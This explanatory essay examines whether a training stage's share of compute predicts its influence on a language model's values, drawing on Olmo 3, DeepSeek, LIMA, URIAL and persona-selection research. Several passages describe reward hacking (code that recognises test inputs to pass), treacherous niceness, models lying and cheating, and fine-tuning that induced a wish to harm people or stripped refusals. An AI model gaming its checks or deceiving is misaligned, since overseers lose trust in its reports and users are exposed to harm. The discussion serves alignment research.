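# Whether a Training Stage's Share of Compute Measures Its Influence on a Model's Values

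## Stages of training and how compute is divided among them

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a neural network that developers train in stages on different material. The network first learns to predict text. Later training turns it into an assistant with a recognisable manner, and further training makes it better at mathematics, programming and long tasks. The stages use very different amounts of computation ("compute").

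Suppose a developer spends half of a model's training compute on reinforcement learning with automatically checked maths and code problems, and well under one percent on training meant to shape the model's character. People disagree about whether this split shows where the model's values come from. Some think a small, well-chosen data set is enough to set a model's values, so it hardly matters how little compute character training receives. Others think the objective that receives most of the optimisation determines the model's dispositions, in which case the maths and code training would matter more. Still others think compute is the wrong unit for the question. Testing these views requires knowing what the stages are, what "half the compute" means (it is less definite than it sounds), and what it would mean for a stage to influence values.

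### The stages in order

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs the network over trillions of tokens of text. A token is a word or part of one. At every position, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and an algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that comes next in the text a little more probable. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The RLHF Book, an online textbook on post-training, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush and then continues with a governor, a senator and fragments of calendar data. Tülu 3 405B, a model with post-training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

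Midtraining uses the same training signal as pretraining, but on a narrower selection of text, such as high-quality web pages, mathematics and code. Developers often also train the model on very long documents at this stage so it can handle longer inputs.

The remaining stages are called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model still predicts the next token, but the text now consists of example responses to prompts, which it learns to imitate. Preference training uses judgements that one whole response is better than another, so they carry information about what to avoid as well as what to produce. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict these judgements, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model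 and trains the language model on the compared pairs of responses.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judgement with an automatic check, such as a unit test for code or a known answer to a maths problem. The model produces several attempts at a problem, called rollouts, and the check scores each one. In GRPO, a common algorithm for this, the weight given to attempt *i* is its reward minus the average reward of its group:

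A_i = R_i − mean(R)

Training makes attempts with a positive A_i more probable and attempts with a negative A_i less probable. If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, every A_i is zero and the problem contributes nothing to training in that round. The check scores the outcome, so a rollout that reaches the right number by a lucky guess gets the same reward as one that reaches it by a sound derivation, unless the developer adds another term to the reward.

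Character training is post-training aimed at a model's personality, manner and stated values. Developers use example responses or preference judgements, as they do in other post-training, so character training differs only in its purpose.

The RLHF Book describes SFT as teaching format and basic instruction-following, preference training as teaching style and hard-to-quantify preferences, and RLVR as improving performance where answers can be checked. This is a fair account of what developers intend, but most of the dispute about values is over whether each stage also has effects beyond its intended purpose.

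Actual pipelines also don't divide as neatly as the list suggests. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes merging reasoning, agent and human-alignment training into one reinforcement learning stage, to keep the model from forgetting one kind of training during the next. Rules score the reasoning and agent tasks, while a model using a rubric scores the general ones. A compute figure for reinforcement learning in that model therefore includes some of the training that shapes its conduct. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek replaced the merged stage with on-policy distillation, in which the final model generates text and learns to match the probabilities that teacher models assign to that text. The teachers are specialist models that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning. One could reasonably include the compute used to train them in the final model's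 total or leave it out.

### Compute share and its units

A stage's compute share is its compute divided by the compute of all the stages together. The usual unit is the arithmetic operation (FLOP, for floating-point operation). The usual alternative is GPU time, the hours for which the developer occupies the chips that do the arithmetic. The two are related by

operations = GPU time × the chip's peak rate × utilisation

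where utilisation is the fraction of the peak rate that the work actually achieves. If utilisation were the same in every stage, the unit would make no difference to the shares.

A training stage's share of GPU time can differ from its share of computation. In pretraining, the text already exists, so a GPU can process thousands of tokens in parallel. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model has to generate its rollouts one token at a time, and the chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. Long rollouts also hold up short ones. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a report on a small open project, the larger model's rollouts averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the limit of 16,384 and took up most of the elapsed time. Generation accounted for 87% of the time in that model's more resource-intensive phase of reinforcement learning.

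A training stage's share of compute depends on whether compute is measured in GPU time or in operations. One online commentator estimates that a run that splits GPU time equally between pretraining and RLVR performs about four operations in pretraining for each one in RLVR. By that estimate, RLVR is 50% of the run in GPU time but about 20%, or 1/(4+1), in operations. At the same rates, RLVR would have to occupy about 80% of the GPU time to account for half of the operations.

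The 4:1 ratio is a guess by someone outside the laboratories. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, assumes utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining and SFT and 5–20% for reinforcement learning. The midpoints of these ranges give a ratio of 2:1 and an RLVR share of a third. The extremes give ratios from 7:1, for a share of 12.5%, to slightly below 1:1, for a share of 57%. So 4:1 is plausible but towards the high end of the range Epoch assumes. *EngGPT2* (2026) provides a measured case, reporting both GPU-hours and operations for a model trained on about 250,000 GPU-hours. Post-training took about 4,000 of those hours, or 1.6%. It used 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations, against 5.5 × 10²² for pretraining, or about 0.6% of the total. Pretraining ran at 21% utilisation and post-training at well below 10%.

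Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measure compute in operations because clock time also depends on how well engineers tuned each stage. For the same reason, compute share here means share of operations unless GPU time is stated. But a count of operations combines different kinds of work. In reinforcement learning, it includes generating rollouts and evaluating rewards as well as updating the model, and only updating changes the weights. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divides compute among these three and wants papers to report the division.

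*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of a whole training pipeline. It covers Olmo 3, a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The table shows the paper's figures for the final training runs of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, Olmo 3 32B Think, along with percentages calculated from those figures.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Share of GPU-hours | Share of energy | Tokens trained on | Share of tokens |
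|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,050,287 | 86.3% | 88.2% | 6 trillion | 95.0% |
| Midtraining and long documents | 52,555 | 4.3% | 4.2% | 250 billion | 4.0% |
| SFT | 18,070 | 1.5% | 1.5% | about 44 billion | 0.7% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 661 | 0.05% | 0.03% | not given | – |
| RLVR | 95,900 | 7.9% | 6.1% | about 18.7 billion | 0.3% |

RLVR used five times the GPU-hours of SFT but trained on fewer than half as many tokens. Most of its compute went to generating rollouts. The GPUs that generated them accounted for 87% of the energy used in the post-training specific to this model, and the GPUs that updated the model were idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for rollouts.

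Morrison and colleagues do not report the number of operations in each stage, but it can be estimated roughly. On the usual approximation, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, and generating takes two. The RLVR updates then account for 0.3% of all operations. The rollouts add another 0.1% if the model generated only as many tokens as it trained on, and about 1% if it generated ten times as many. So RLVR took 8% of the GPU time but probably around 1% of the operations or less, a wider gap than the commentator's 4:1.

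The shares also depend on which runs are counted. Experiments, failed runs and rehearsals made up 82% of the GPU-hours that went into Olmo 3, and they were spread unevenly across the stages. Including them lowers pretraining's share of the family's GPU-hours from 86% to 49% and raises reinforcement learning's from 8% to 17%. These extra runs used electricity and guided the developers' choices of data and reward, but they never changed the released models' weights, so they don't measure how much training the final model received. Calendar time is an even worse measure. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that pretraining and midtraining took about 47 days and post-training about 9, which would make post-training 16% of the schedule, including repeated trial runs.

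### What developers have disclosed

No frontier developer publishes a full breakdown of training compute by stage. The public information consists of a few tables from makers of open models and isolated sentences from other developers.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2,664,000 GPU-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the context and 5,000 for post-training, so post-training took about 0.2% of the total. But part of the post-training consisted of distilling reasoning ability from DeepSeek's R1 series of models, and the table doesn't include the compute used to train those models. R1 itself, which was built on the same base model as V3 according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), used 147,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. The RLHF Book, which relays that number, puts it at about 5% of the 2.8 million GPU-hours used for the base model. By December 2025, DeepSeek was reporting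 a post-training budget for V3.2 "exceeding 10% of the pre-training cost", which is only a lower bound and covers all of post-training, not just reinforcement learning.

Elsewhere the growth looks faster, though there is less evidence. In June 2025, the industry analysts Patel and AJ judged in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that laboratories were still using little compute for reinforcement learning compared with pretraining. A month later, xAI announced in *Grok 4* (2025) that it had run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with more than ten times the compute used previously. The journalist Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, took the tenfold increase to be relative to Grok 3. The announcement fits many people's picture of a model that is "half RL", but xAI didn't give figures for each stage or say what unit it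 was using. If "pretraining scale" refers to GPU time, the worked example above applies, and reinforcement learning could have been closer to 20% of Grok 4's training operations.

The most explicit claim that post-training has overtaken pretraining comes from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the model received twenty times more reinforcement learning than its predecessor, starting from the same pretrained model, and that post-training compute "even surpasses" the compute used to pretrain the base. By that account, post-training used more than half of the total, though Cursor does not name the unit of compute. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes 85% of the later model's compute to "additional training and RL" on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the developer Moonshot. Cursor's training on top of Kimi K2.5 has included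 continued pretraining on code as well as reinforcement learning, so 85% is only an upper limit on reinforcement learning's share.

Small developers that start from someone else's model can spend most of their own compute on a late stage of training. The CantoneseLLM v2 project spent 1,697 GPU-hours on RLVR and 327 on continued pretraining, SFT and preference training combined, so RLVR made up 84% of the project's GPU-hours. Including the original pretraining of the models it started from would make that share far smaller.

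The disclosures indicate that reinforcement learning's share of training compute grew from negligible in late 2024 to substantial by early 2026, when it may have been the largest share for some coding models. They do not support a precise figure for any frontier general-purpose model. None of them reports compute for character training separately, so the "well under one percent" in the opening question is an inference from how little data such training seems to need.

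### Values, influence and persistence

Here, a model's values are the stable tendencies in what it endorses, refuses and pursues, as far as behavioural tests reveal them. This definition takes no position on whether a model holds values the way a person does. It covers what a model does as well as what it says, so if a model praises honesty in conversation but tampers with the tests in a coding task, both count as evidence of its values.

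The influence of a stage is how much the model's values would differ if the developer removed that stage or changed its data or reward. Measuring it requires two finished models whose training differs only in that one change, and the influence is the distance between their results on the same battery of tests. Persistence is how far values set by one stage survive later training. Observing it requires only one model, tested when the stage ends and again after the later stages. For example, SFT might instil a firm habit of refusing certain requests, and RLVR might then wear that habit away. The effect of SFT would be large but have low persistence, and removing the SFT stage would have made little difference to the finished model.

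None of these definitions includes compute. A stage's share of compute could still be a useful proxy for its influence, as a building's floor area is for its heating bill, if stages with more compute reliably made more difference. There are reasons to doubt that they do, even before looking at any experiments on values.

GPU time can change while the training stays the same. Morrison and colleagues estimate that continuous batching, a scheduling technique, avoided 54% waste from rollouts of uneven length. Without it, RLVR would have taken a larger share of the GPU time and could have produced the same model. A count of operations depends less on such engineering choices, but it also doesn't reflect the content of the training. If two RLVR runs have identical budgets, but one uses sound tests and the other uses tests a model can pass by cheating, their compute shares are the same, yet the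 models would probably learn different habits.

Shares of compute also have to add up to 100%, but influences don't. If we measure influence by removing a stage, pretraining is responsible for practically everything, whatever its share, because a network with random weights would almost never earn a reward in reinforcement learning. Changing the pretraining data is a more informative test, but even then the stages interact. Shen and colleagues trained small models on chess games and then applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on chess puzzles, varying the compute of both stages. Models with more pretraining improved faster per tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, so how much the later stage achieved depended on the earlier one. For a 20-million-parameter model, the share of reinforcement learning that gave the best first-attempt score also rose from 5%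 to 32% as the total budget grew. The study measured chess skill rather than values, but it shows how hard it is to credit an outcome to one stage when each changes what the other can do.

Shen and colleagues studied chess because the same sweep on frontier language models would be prohibitively expensive, and because ordinary pretraining text is too vast and mixed for anyone to trace a behaviour to it with confidence. The same two obstacles make it hard to measure a training stage's influence on values. Measuring it directly in a frontier model would require retraining the model with one stage altered, so compute share, which the developer already knows, is a tempting substitute.

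## The case that a small data set can set a model's values

People who hold the small-data view think a stage's share of compute is a poor substitute for retraining the model with that stage altered. They think pretraining gives a model most of what it needs to be an assistant, and that a few hundred or a few thousand well-chosen examples can then determine how the assistant behaves. The view grew out of a 2023 result about chat assistants that had little to do with values. Extending that result to values takes several more steps, some better supported than others.

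### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". By alignment they meant the training that turns a base model into an assistant, which at the time was usually SFT on a very large set of examples, often followed by RLHF. They reasoned that if the hypothesis is true, a fairly small set of examples should be enough for this training.

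To test this, the researchers trained LLaMa, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on exactly 1,000 prompts with responses. Of these, 400 came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for creative writing and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200. The prompts covered many subjects, but the responses shared the style of a helpful assistant. The set contained about 750,000 tokens. The researchers trained on it repeatedly and kept a version from between the fifth and the tenth pass, so the finished model had processed at most 7.5 million tokens from the set. That is less than a thousandth of one percent of the compute used in a pretraining run of a trillion tokens.

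Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses to 300 new prompts with those of other models, one model at a time, and either picked the better response or judged that neither was significantly better. LIMA won or tied in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model that had gone through RLHF. It also tended to beat a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In separate experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model, using up to 16 times as much data brought no improvement, while filtering the examples for quality raised the average helpfulness score by half a point on a six-point scale.

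Thirty extra examples made a visible difference when they covered something new. LIMA's original 1,000 training examples included no multi-turn conversations, and the model failed in 15 of 42 turns when the team tested it in conversation. After they added 30 sample dialogues and retrained it, it failed in 1 of 46. Zhou and colleagues concluded, roughly, that the model could already hold a conversation and needed only a little training to bring that ability out.

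It is less clear how carefully one has to choose the thousand examples. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues took the 1,000 longest responses from standard data sets and found that models trained on them consistently beat models trained on sets chosen by more elaborate methods, with GPT-4 and PaLM-2 as judges. This could mean that small sets work even without expert curation, or that those judges are biased toward long answers.

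Only a small part of LIMA's training data concerned anything like values. Thirteen of the training prompts were toxic or malicious to some degree, and the team answered them with full or partial refusals that explained why. They then tested the finished model on 30 sensitive prompts. It responded safely to 80% of them, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. In one failure, the user wanted to slip something that would "look natural" into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, and the model suggested an antihistamine and explained how to give it.

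So the finished model tended to refuse, but not reliably. It is unknown how much of that tendency came from the 13 examples, because measuring their influence would require a second model trained without them. An early online critique pointed out that the team had tested only LIMA on the 30 prompts, so there was no way to tell whether 80% was good. It also objected that the study used no standard benchmarks and that counting ties with wins made LIMA look better than it was, when Claude had won outright in 54% of their comparisons and lost outright in 24%. Other readers replied that human judgement is often better evidence than benchmarks, whose questions can leak into training data, and that GPT-4 was the strongest model available for comparison.

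Those replies seem fair as a defence of LIMA's general quality, but they give less support to a claim about its values. A model that gives excellent answers nine times out of ten and abusive ones the tenth time could do well in a preference study without having a stable tendency to be decent. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that LIMA was less robust than commercial products and that an adversarial prompt or an unlucky sample could produce a weak response.

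### Assistant behaviour without training

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) presents URIAL, a method that replaces further training with a fixed text of 1,011 tokens placed before the user's question. The text describes in general terms a helpful, honest and harmless assistant that may decline controversial requests, then gives three sample exchanges in a suitable style. The base model's weights do not change, so this "stage" has a zero share of training compute.

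The team tested it on 800 ordinary instructions and 200 harmful or manipulative ones. GPT-4 scored the answers to the ordinary instructions for qualities such as helpfulness and clarity, and ChatGPT scored the answers to the others for safety. All scores run from 1 to 5. The table gives the average over all qualities first and the safety score second.

| Base model | Bare question template | URIAL, three examples | Developer's own tuned version |
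|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2.90 / 1.57 | 4.33 / 4.29 | 4.47 / 5.00 |
| Mistral-7b | not given | 4.63 / 4.92 | 4.44 / 4.75 |
| Llama-2-70b | 3.33 / 1.50 | 4.74 / 4.96 | 4.67 / 5.00 |

The safety scores are the most important result here, and they support the small-data view of values more directly than any result in LIMA. Lin and colleagues tested Llama-2-70b with a prompt containing a general description of a responsible assistant and a single example, about renewable energy. It scored 4.88 for safety, up from 1.50 with the bare template. This prompt contained no refusal for the base model to copy, whereas one of the three standard examples shows the assistant handling a question about torturing a friend who stole money. The base model must have learned from its pretraining text how a responsible assistant would respond to a harmful request, and the description was enough to bring that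 out.

They also checked which tokens tuning changes. For each token in a tuned model's responses, they looked at how highly the base model ranked it, given the same preceding text. For Llama-2-7b and its chat version, the tuned model's token was the base model's first choice in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. The tokens that differed were mostly greetings, connecting words and words of caution or refusal, such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry". Factual content rarely differed. The team considers this direct evidence that tuning teaches style, while knowledge comes from the base model.

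This is persuasive evidence about knowledge, but a count of tokens can mislead when the question is about values. A refusal and a set of instructions for making a weapon differ in their first few words, and the rest of each response follows from those words. The test always gives the base model the tuned model's preceding words, so after an apology the base model will continue the refusal, and only the first few tokens count as changed. A model's conduct could therefore reverse completely while more than 90% of its tokens counted as unchanged. Refusals also reflect the model's values, so classing them as style, alongside greetings, is misleading.

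A prompt also affects a model only while it is in the context, because it doesn't change the weights. Lin and colleagues did not recommend prompting as a general replacement for training, since models may still need tuning for programming, mathematics and work as agents.

### How much information adaptation takes

The original hypothesis did not define "knowledge", "capabilities" or "format" exactly, and critics tested it in several ways that its supporters might not have accepted. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025), in the RLHF Book, took it to imply that a model's performance on a task should level off after a little fine-tuning, but on many tasks performance keeps rising as the training data grows. Chen and colleagues (2025) defined superficial knowledge as what a model can gain from changes to its last linear layer alone, and found that reasoning tasks such as grade-school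 maths problems need more than that. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) likewise concluded that reasoning abilities might be less superficial than earlier work suggested.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to settle this by giving the hypothesis a definition that one can measure. They define a task T as a distribution of inputs together with a function that scores outputs. For the grade-school problems, an answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score on average:

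C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

For most interesting tasks this number must be very large. A program that solves word problems from scratch has to contain some way of understanding English, planning a solution and doing the arithmetic. Now suppose the program can use the weights θ of a pretrained model for free:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }

With access to the pretrained model, the program might need little more than an instruction and an example or two. On this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many useful tasks require a long program without the model but only a short one with it.

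Nobody can compute either number exactly, because there is no general way to prove that a shorter program doesn't exist. But any program that works gives an upper limit on the second number. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built three kinds of program. One kind stores a prompt, another stores training examples and fine-tunes the model on them when the program runs, and the third stores a small set of additional weights to attach to the model. A program's length is the size of its Python script plus whatever it stores, excluding standard software libraries. Any stored text is compressed using the model's own predictions, so text the model predicts well takes up few bits.

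The paper reports results on three tasks for base versions of SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B. Without adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. By the paper's measurements, the script alone takes at least 2,832 bits for the methods that store text, which leaves less than 200 bytes of information specific to maths. In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

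A few kilobytes are often enough for good performance, but not for the best performance available. On the third task, which was to follow simple rules such as writing only in lowercase, the best scores took programs of slightly more than a megabyte. SmolLM3's maths score did not level off until the program reached about 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of the entire model.

The paper answers Raghavendra and colleagues and Lambert in the same way. A task can require little information to reach a score of 72% and much more to reach 90%, so performance that keeps rising with more data doesn't contradict the hypothesis once the target score is part of the definition. This answer works, but it makes the hypothesis weaker than many people took it to be. In response to Chen and colleagues, the paper shows that retraining only the last layer produces programs that are neither short nor accurate, so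 that method's failure on reasoning tasks reveals little about how much information the tasks require.

The team then compared untrained, pretrained and post-trained versions of the two smaller models. Pretraining raised the best maths score they could get from Olmo 3 7B from 1.1% to 67.6%, but reaching that score took a program of about 600 kilobytes. With the post-trained version, programs longer than about a kilobyte hardly improved performance, so post-training had made it much easier to reach a score that pretraining had made possible. Some of this may be because the developers of both models had included training data for these tasks in post-training. The researchers ran two further tasks to separate the effects.

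However, the paper measures the length of the final program and ignores the effort of finding it, so a short program can still take a lot of training to find. The programs that store additional weights, for example, came from training on the full data set, which for maths had 395,000 examples. The result makes it plausible that a small data set could produce a given behaviour, but it doesn't show developers how to choose that data set.

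None of the three tasks tests values. A task could in principle do so by presenting moral dilemmas or tempting requests and scoring whether the model gives the wanted response. But people would disagree about the scoring, and an average score would hide the rare failures that matter most. More worryingly, if a few hundred bytes can turn a base model into one that refuses to help with weapons, a similar amount might also turn it into one that never refuses.

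### What a small signal can redirect

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, ran an experiment closer to the question of values because it compares what a model represents with what it answers. He asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a human or an AI. He also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Post-training made the answers worse on average.

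Post-training had the opposite effect on another judgement, whether a statement is true. Laubrock gave the models true and false statements, some containing a negation. Probes could detect almost perfectly in every model whether a statement was true, but several base models did not use this information in their answers until they were post-trained.

He then added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to one model's fine-tuning data and left the rest the same, so the change properly measures the influence of those texts. The model's answers about authorship improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on chat messages it now tended to attribute human messages to an AI and AI messages to humans. The probes changed little.

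Two thousand examples were enough to change which way a judgement went, largely by changing how the model used information it already had. Laubrock considers this mostly consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis as far as the representation of the text is concerned. But he also found that the changes reach into the early layers of the network, so they are not superficial in the sense of affecting only the last steps of processing. The chat messages are a worry for the small-data view, because the added data didn't cover them and the model learned something false about them, even though every label in that data was correct. Training on a small set of examples of honest conduct might go wrong in the same way in situations unlike the examples.

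### Selecting a persona

To extend the argument from format to values, we need to explain why a few examples would affect a model's conduct in situations they don't mention. Marks, Lindsey and Olah give the most developed explanation in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). All three work at Anthropic, which develops Claude, and they credit the underlying idea to earlier writers.

In their account, a base model learns to portray people because predicting text requires it. To continue a story about two colleagues competing for a job, for example, the model has to infer what each wants and how each would act, and to continue a forum argument, it has to imitate the people arguing. Pretraining therefore produces a model that can portray many characters, or personas. Post-training refines one of these, the Assistant, and makes it the character that users normally meet.

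In the more formal version of *The Persona Selection Model*, pretraining gives the model a probability distribution over possible Assistants, some helpful, some rude, some manipulative. Each training example then counts as evidence. If a response y to a prompt x is what a helpful character would write, training on it raises the probability of helpful characters and lowers that of the others. Written as Bayes' rule, this is

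P(persona | examples) ∝ P(persona) × P(y₁ | x₁, persona) × P(y₂ | x₂, persona) × …

Marks and his co-authors give no figure for how much data this takes, but the formula suggests why a small amount could be enough. Suppose that an unwanted persona starts out a million times more probable than the wanted one, and that the wanted persona is twice as likely to produce each example. Twenty independent examples then make the two about equally probable, because 2²⁰ is about a million, and another ten make the wanted persona about a thousand times more probable. Real training is less tidy, because gradient updates only resemble Bayesian ones and examples in a data set overlap. Still, on this picture an example's influence depends on how sharply it distinguishes between characters, not on how much compute it uses. A short reply to someone who asks for help with a lie distinguishes between them much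 more than a correct 10,000-token solution to an algebra problem, which almost any competent character, honest or not, could have written.

Some of the evidence comes from fine-tuning that had unexpectedly broad effects. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which a model trained to write insecure code began to express a desire to harm people. When the researchers changed the prompts so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, the broad change did not appear. The responses were essentially the same in both cases, and so, presumably, was the compute, yet the effects on the model's values were different. The examples implied a character who sabotages users in the first case and one who follows instructions in the second.

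Two findings from inside the networks also fit the idea that post-training selects from characters the model already has. Researchers found a feature in GPT-4o that controls this kind of broad misbehaviour and also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Another group found a direction in several models' activations that corresponds to being the Assistant. It exists in the base versions too, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues caution that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features that post-training creates, so researchers could overestimate how much carries over.

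Personas would also explain how a few examples can change behavior that the examples don't cover. *A Case for Model Persona Research* describes personas as bundles of traits that correlate in the pretraining data. If patient, candid people in books and forums also tend to keep promises, then training a model to be patient and candid should make it somewhat more likely to keep promises. The model would pick up the other traits in the bundle without being trained on examples of them, including any the developer doesn't want.

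Proponents of the persona selection model acknowledge its limits. They allow that post-training can teach new skills, such as the syntax for calling software tools. They don't claim that the Assistant is one consistent character in every context, or that a model always stays in character. They also leave open how much of an AI system's behaviour the persona explains. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* applies the persona selection model to three common alignment techniques and finds that the verdict on each depends on how much the persona explains.

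### The missing premise

The superficial alignment hypothesis is about knowledge and format, so even if it is entirely true, it doesn't establish that a small data set can set a model's values. That conclusion also requires that the desired values are already in the model, in some usable form, and only need to be selected.

The premise that a base model has already learned the desired character is plausible for ordinary decency. Human writing contains plenty of kind, honest and careful people, and the safety scores that URIAL obtained from base models without further training would be hard to explain otherwise. The premise is doubtful for some other traits that developers want in an AI. Marks and colleagues list several that rarely appear in fiction, including comfort with being switched off or modified, uncertainty about one's own nature, and the ability to coordinate with many copies of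 oneself. Fictional AIs are also often bad role models. Early in post-training, AI assistants sometimes say they want to take over the world to make paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues propose writing stories about AIs that behave admirably and adding them to pretraining or midtraining. Training on such stories might still take little compute, but by proposing them, Marks and colleagues concede that post-training can't select a character that the base model has never learned.

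Selection also depends on examples on which the candidates would respond differently. Suppose one character is always honest and another is honest only when someone might check. If someone could check the answer in every training example, both characters would give the same responses, so even a million examples would leave the odds between them where pretraining put them. Using more compute to train on the same kind of data wouldn't change those odds either.

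Even a successful selection may not last. If twenty well-chosen examples can move a model from one character to another, twenty opposing examples can move it back, and brief fine-tuning does sometimes remove a model's refusals. A long run of reinforcement learning contains far more than twenty episodes. Most of them may provide almost no evidence about character, but under the persona selection model, small biases in the same direction accumulate. If 14,000 independent episodes each favoured an unwanted persona by only one part in a thousand, together they would multiply the odds of that persona by about a million.

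## The case that the stage with the most optimisation decides dispositions

On the dominant-optimisation view, the objective that a developer applies longest and hardest eventually decides how a model behaves, because many small updates in one direction can outweigh a few large ones. Suppose SFT has taught a model to admit when it can't finish a programming task. The developer then uses RLVR, scoring the model's code with unit tests. On some problems, an attempt that admits failure scores 0, while one that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs scores 1. The update makes cheating slightly more likely and admitting failure slightly less likely. Each update has little effect, but RLVR makes a great many of them after the SFT that taught the habit has ended.

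Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, considers a model that understands its own training. If such a model pursues anything other than a high score, the argument goes, it will sometimes score lower than if it cared only about the score, and training will then modify it to care about the score more. So for a capable enough model, the strategy that training reinforces most is trying to get reinforced. Kokotajlo presents this as one of six hypotheses about the goals of future AI systems and says he is extremely uncertain which is right.

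### One premise, two forecasts

The premise supports opposite forecasts, depending on which stage dominates. If pretraining dominates, a model should stay close to the patterns in human writing, good and bad, and later training should only adjust them. If RLVR comes to dominate, the model should become disposed to seek high scores, with a human manner left over from pretraining. The forecast can also depend on the unit of compute, since RLVR's share is usually larger in GPU time than in operations.

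In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues for both halves of this case. He works on the safety of future AI that would learn the way the brain does, and he uses current language models mainly as a contrast. He guesses that when a current model produces something skilful, about 99% of the explanation is that a person would write the same in similar circumstances, and post-training supplies the other 1%.

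He thinks imitation makes models safer because of how pretraining works. A person who sees someone queue for ice cream will join the queue only if she wants to. A base model copies mechanically, since training turns the observation that a certain word comes next into a tendency to write that word. The model also picks up the habits and desires behind human behaviour. In human writing, kindness is seldom part of a ruthless scheme, so a model that imitates kind people probably isn't scheming either.

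Byrnes still held in 2026 that most of what models can do comes from imitation, although he accepted that RLVR might take a fifth of training compute or even more than half. He compared RLVR to an elephant in the room and imitation to Mount Everest. He argues partly from an estimate that RLVR conveys little information per unit of compute, and partly from the fact that a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, remains mostly readable. The reward usually ignores the wording of that text, so he would expect the wording to have drifted towards gibberish if RLVR had changed the model as much as pretraining did.

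A reader objected that readable text is weak evidence about what happens inside the network. Mathematicians write down new ideas in familiar terms, and a model could likewise reason in new ways while its text stayed legible. Byrnes replied that he was denying only a total transformation. This reasonably defends the claim about capabilities, but a model's values could change a great deal without one.

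Byrnes's pessimistic forecast starts from a diagram that he calls oversimplified. It divides a model's behaviour into sincere niceness, niceness that would turn into betrayal given the opportunity, and a remainder that is incoherent or bad-tempered. Pretraining on human text produces far more of the first than the second. RLHF then rewards whatever looks nice, which shrinks the remainder but leaves the ratio of sincere to treacherous niceness unchanged, because raters can't tell the two apart. RLVR rewards success by any available means, so Byrnes expects it to enlarge the treacherous part at the expense of the other two. The longer it runs, the more he expects it to dilute the niceness that came from imitation.

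Byrnes based the sizes of the slices on general arguments and on users' reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones, not on measurements. He also suggests thinking of RLVR as having an exchange rate between gains in competence and a worsening ratio of sincere to treacherous behaviour. Early training environments had bugs that let models succeed by cheating, so fixing the bugs should improve the rate. He doesn't know whether it could ever reach zero.

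The argument depends heavily on how much dilution each unit of RLVR causes. On the simplest reading, total dilution is this rate multiplied by the amount of RLVR, so a short run could do serious damage if the rate is high, and even the longest run would do none if the rate is zero. A developer who knows only the share of compute knows the amount of RLVR but not the rate.

One reader challenged Byrnes on this in 2026. The reader granted that almost all the information in a model comes from pretraining, but noted that much of it is facts such as which pastry a certain bakery is known for. Goals and dispositions might take very little information and matter far more. The reader also argued that no one has a reasonable bound on how quickly RLVR dilutes the niceness that SFT and RLHF produce. The result might be a ruthless agent with a few human reflexes, or an enthusiastic human-like character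 with some ruthless instincts that it would reject on reflection.

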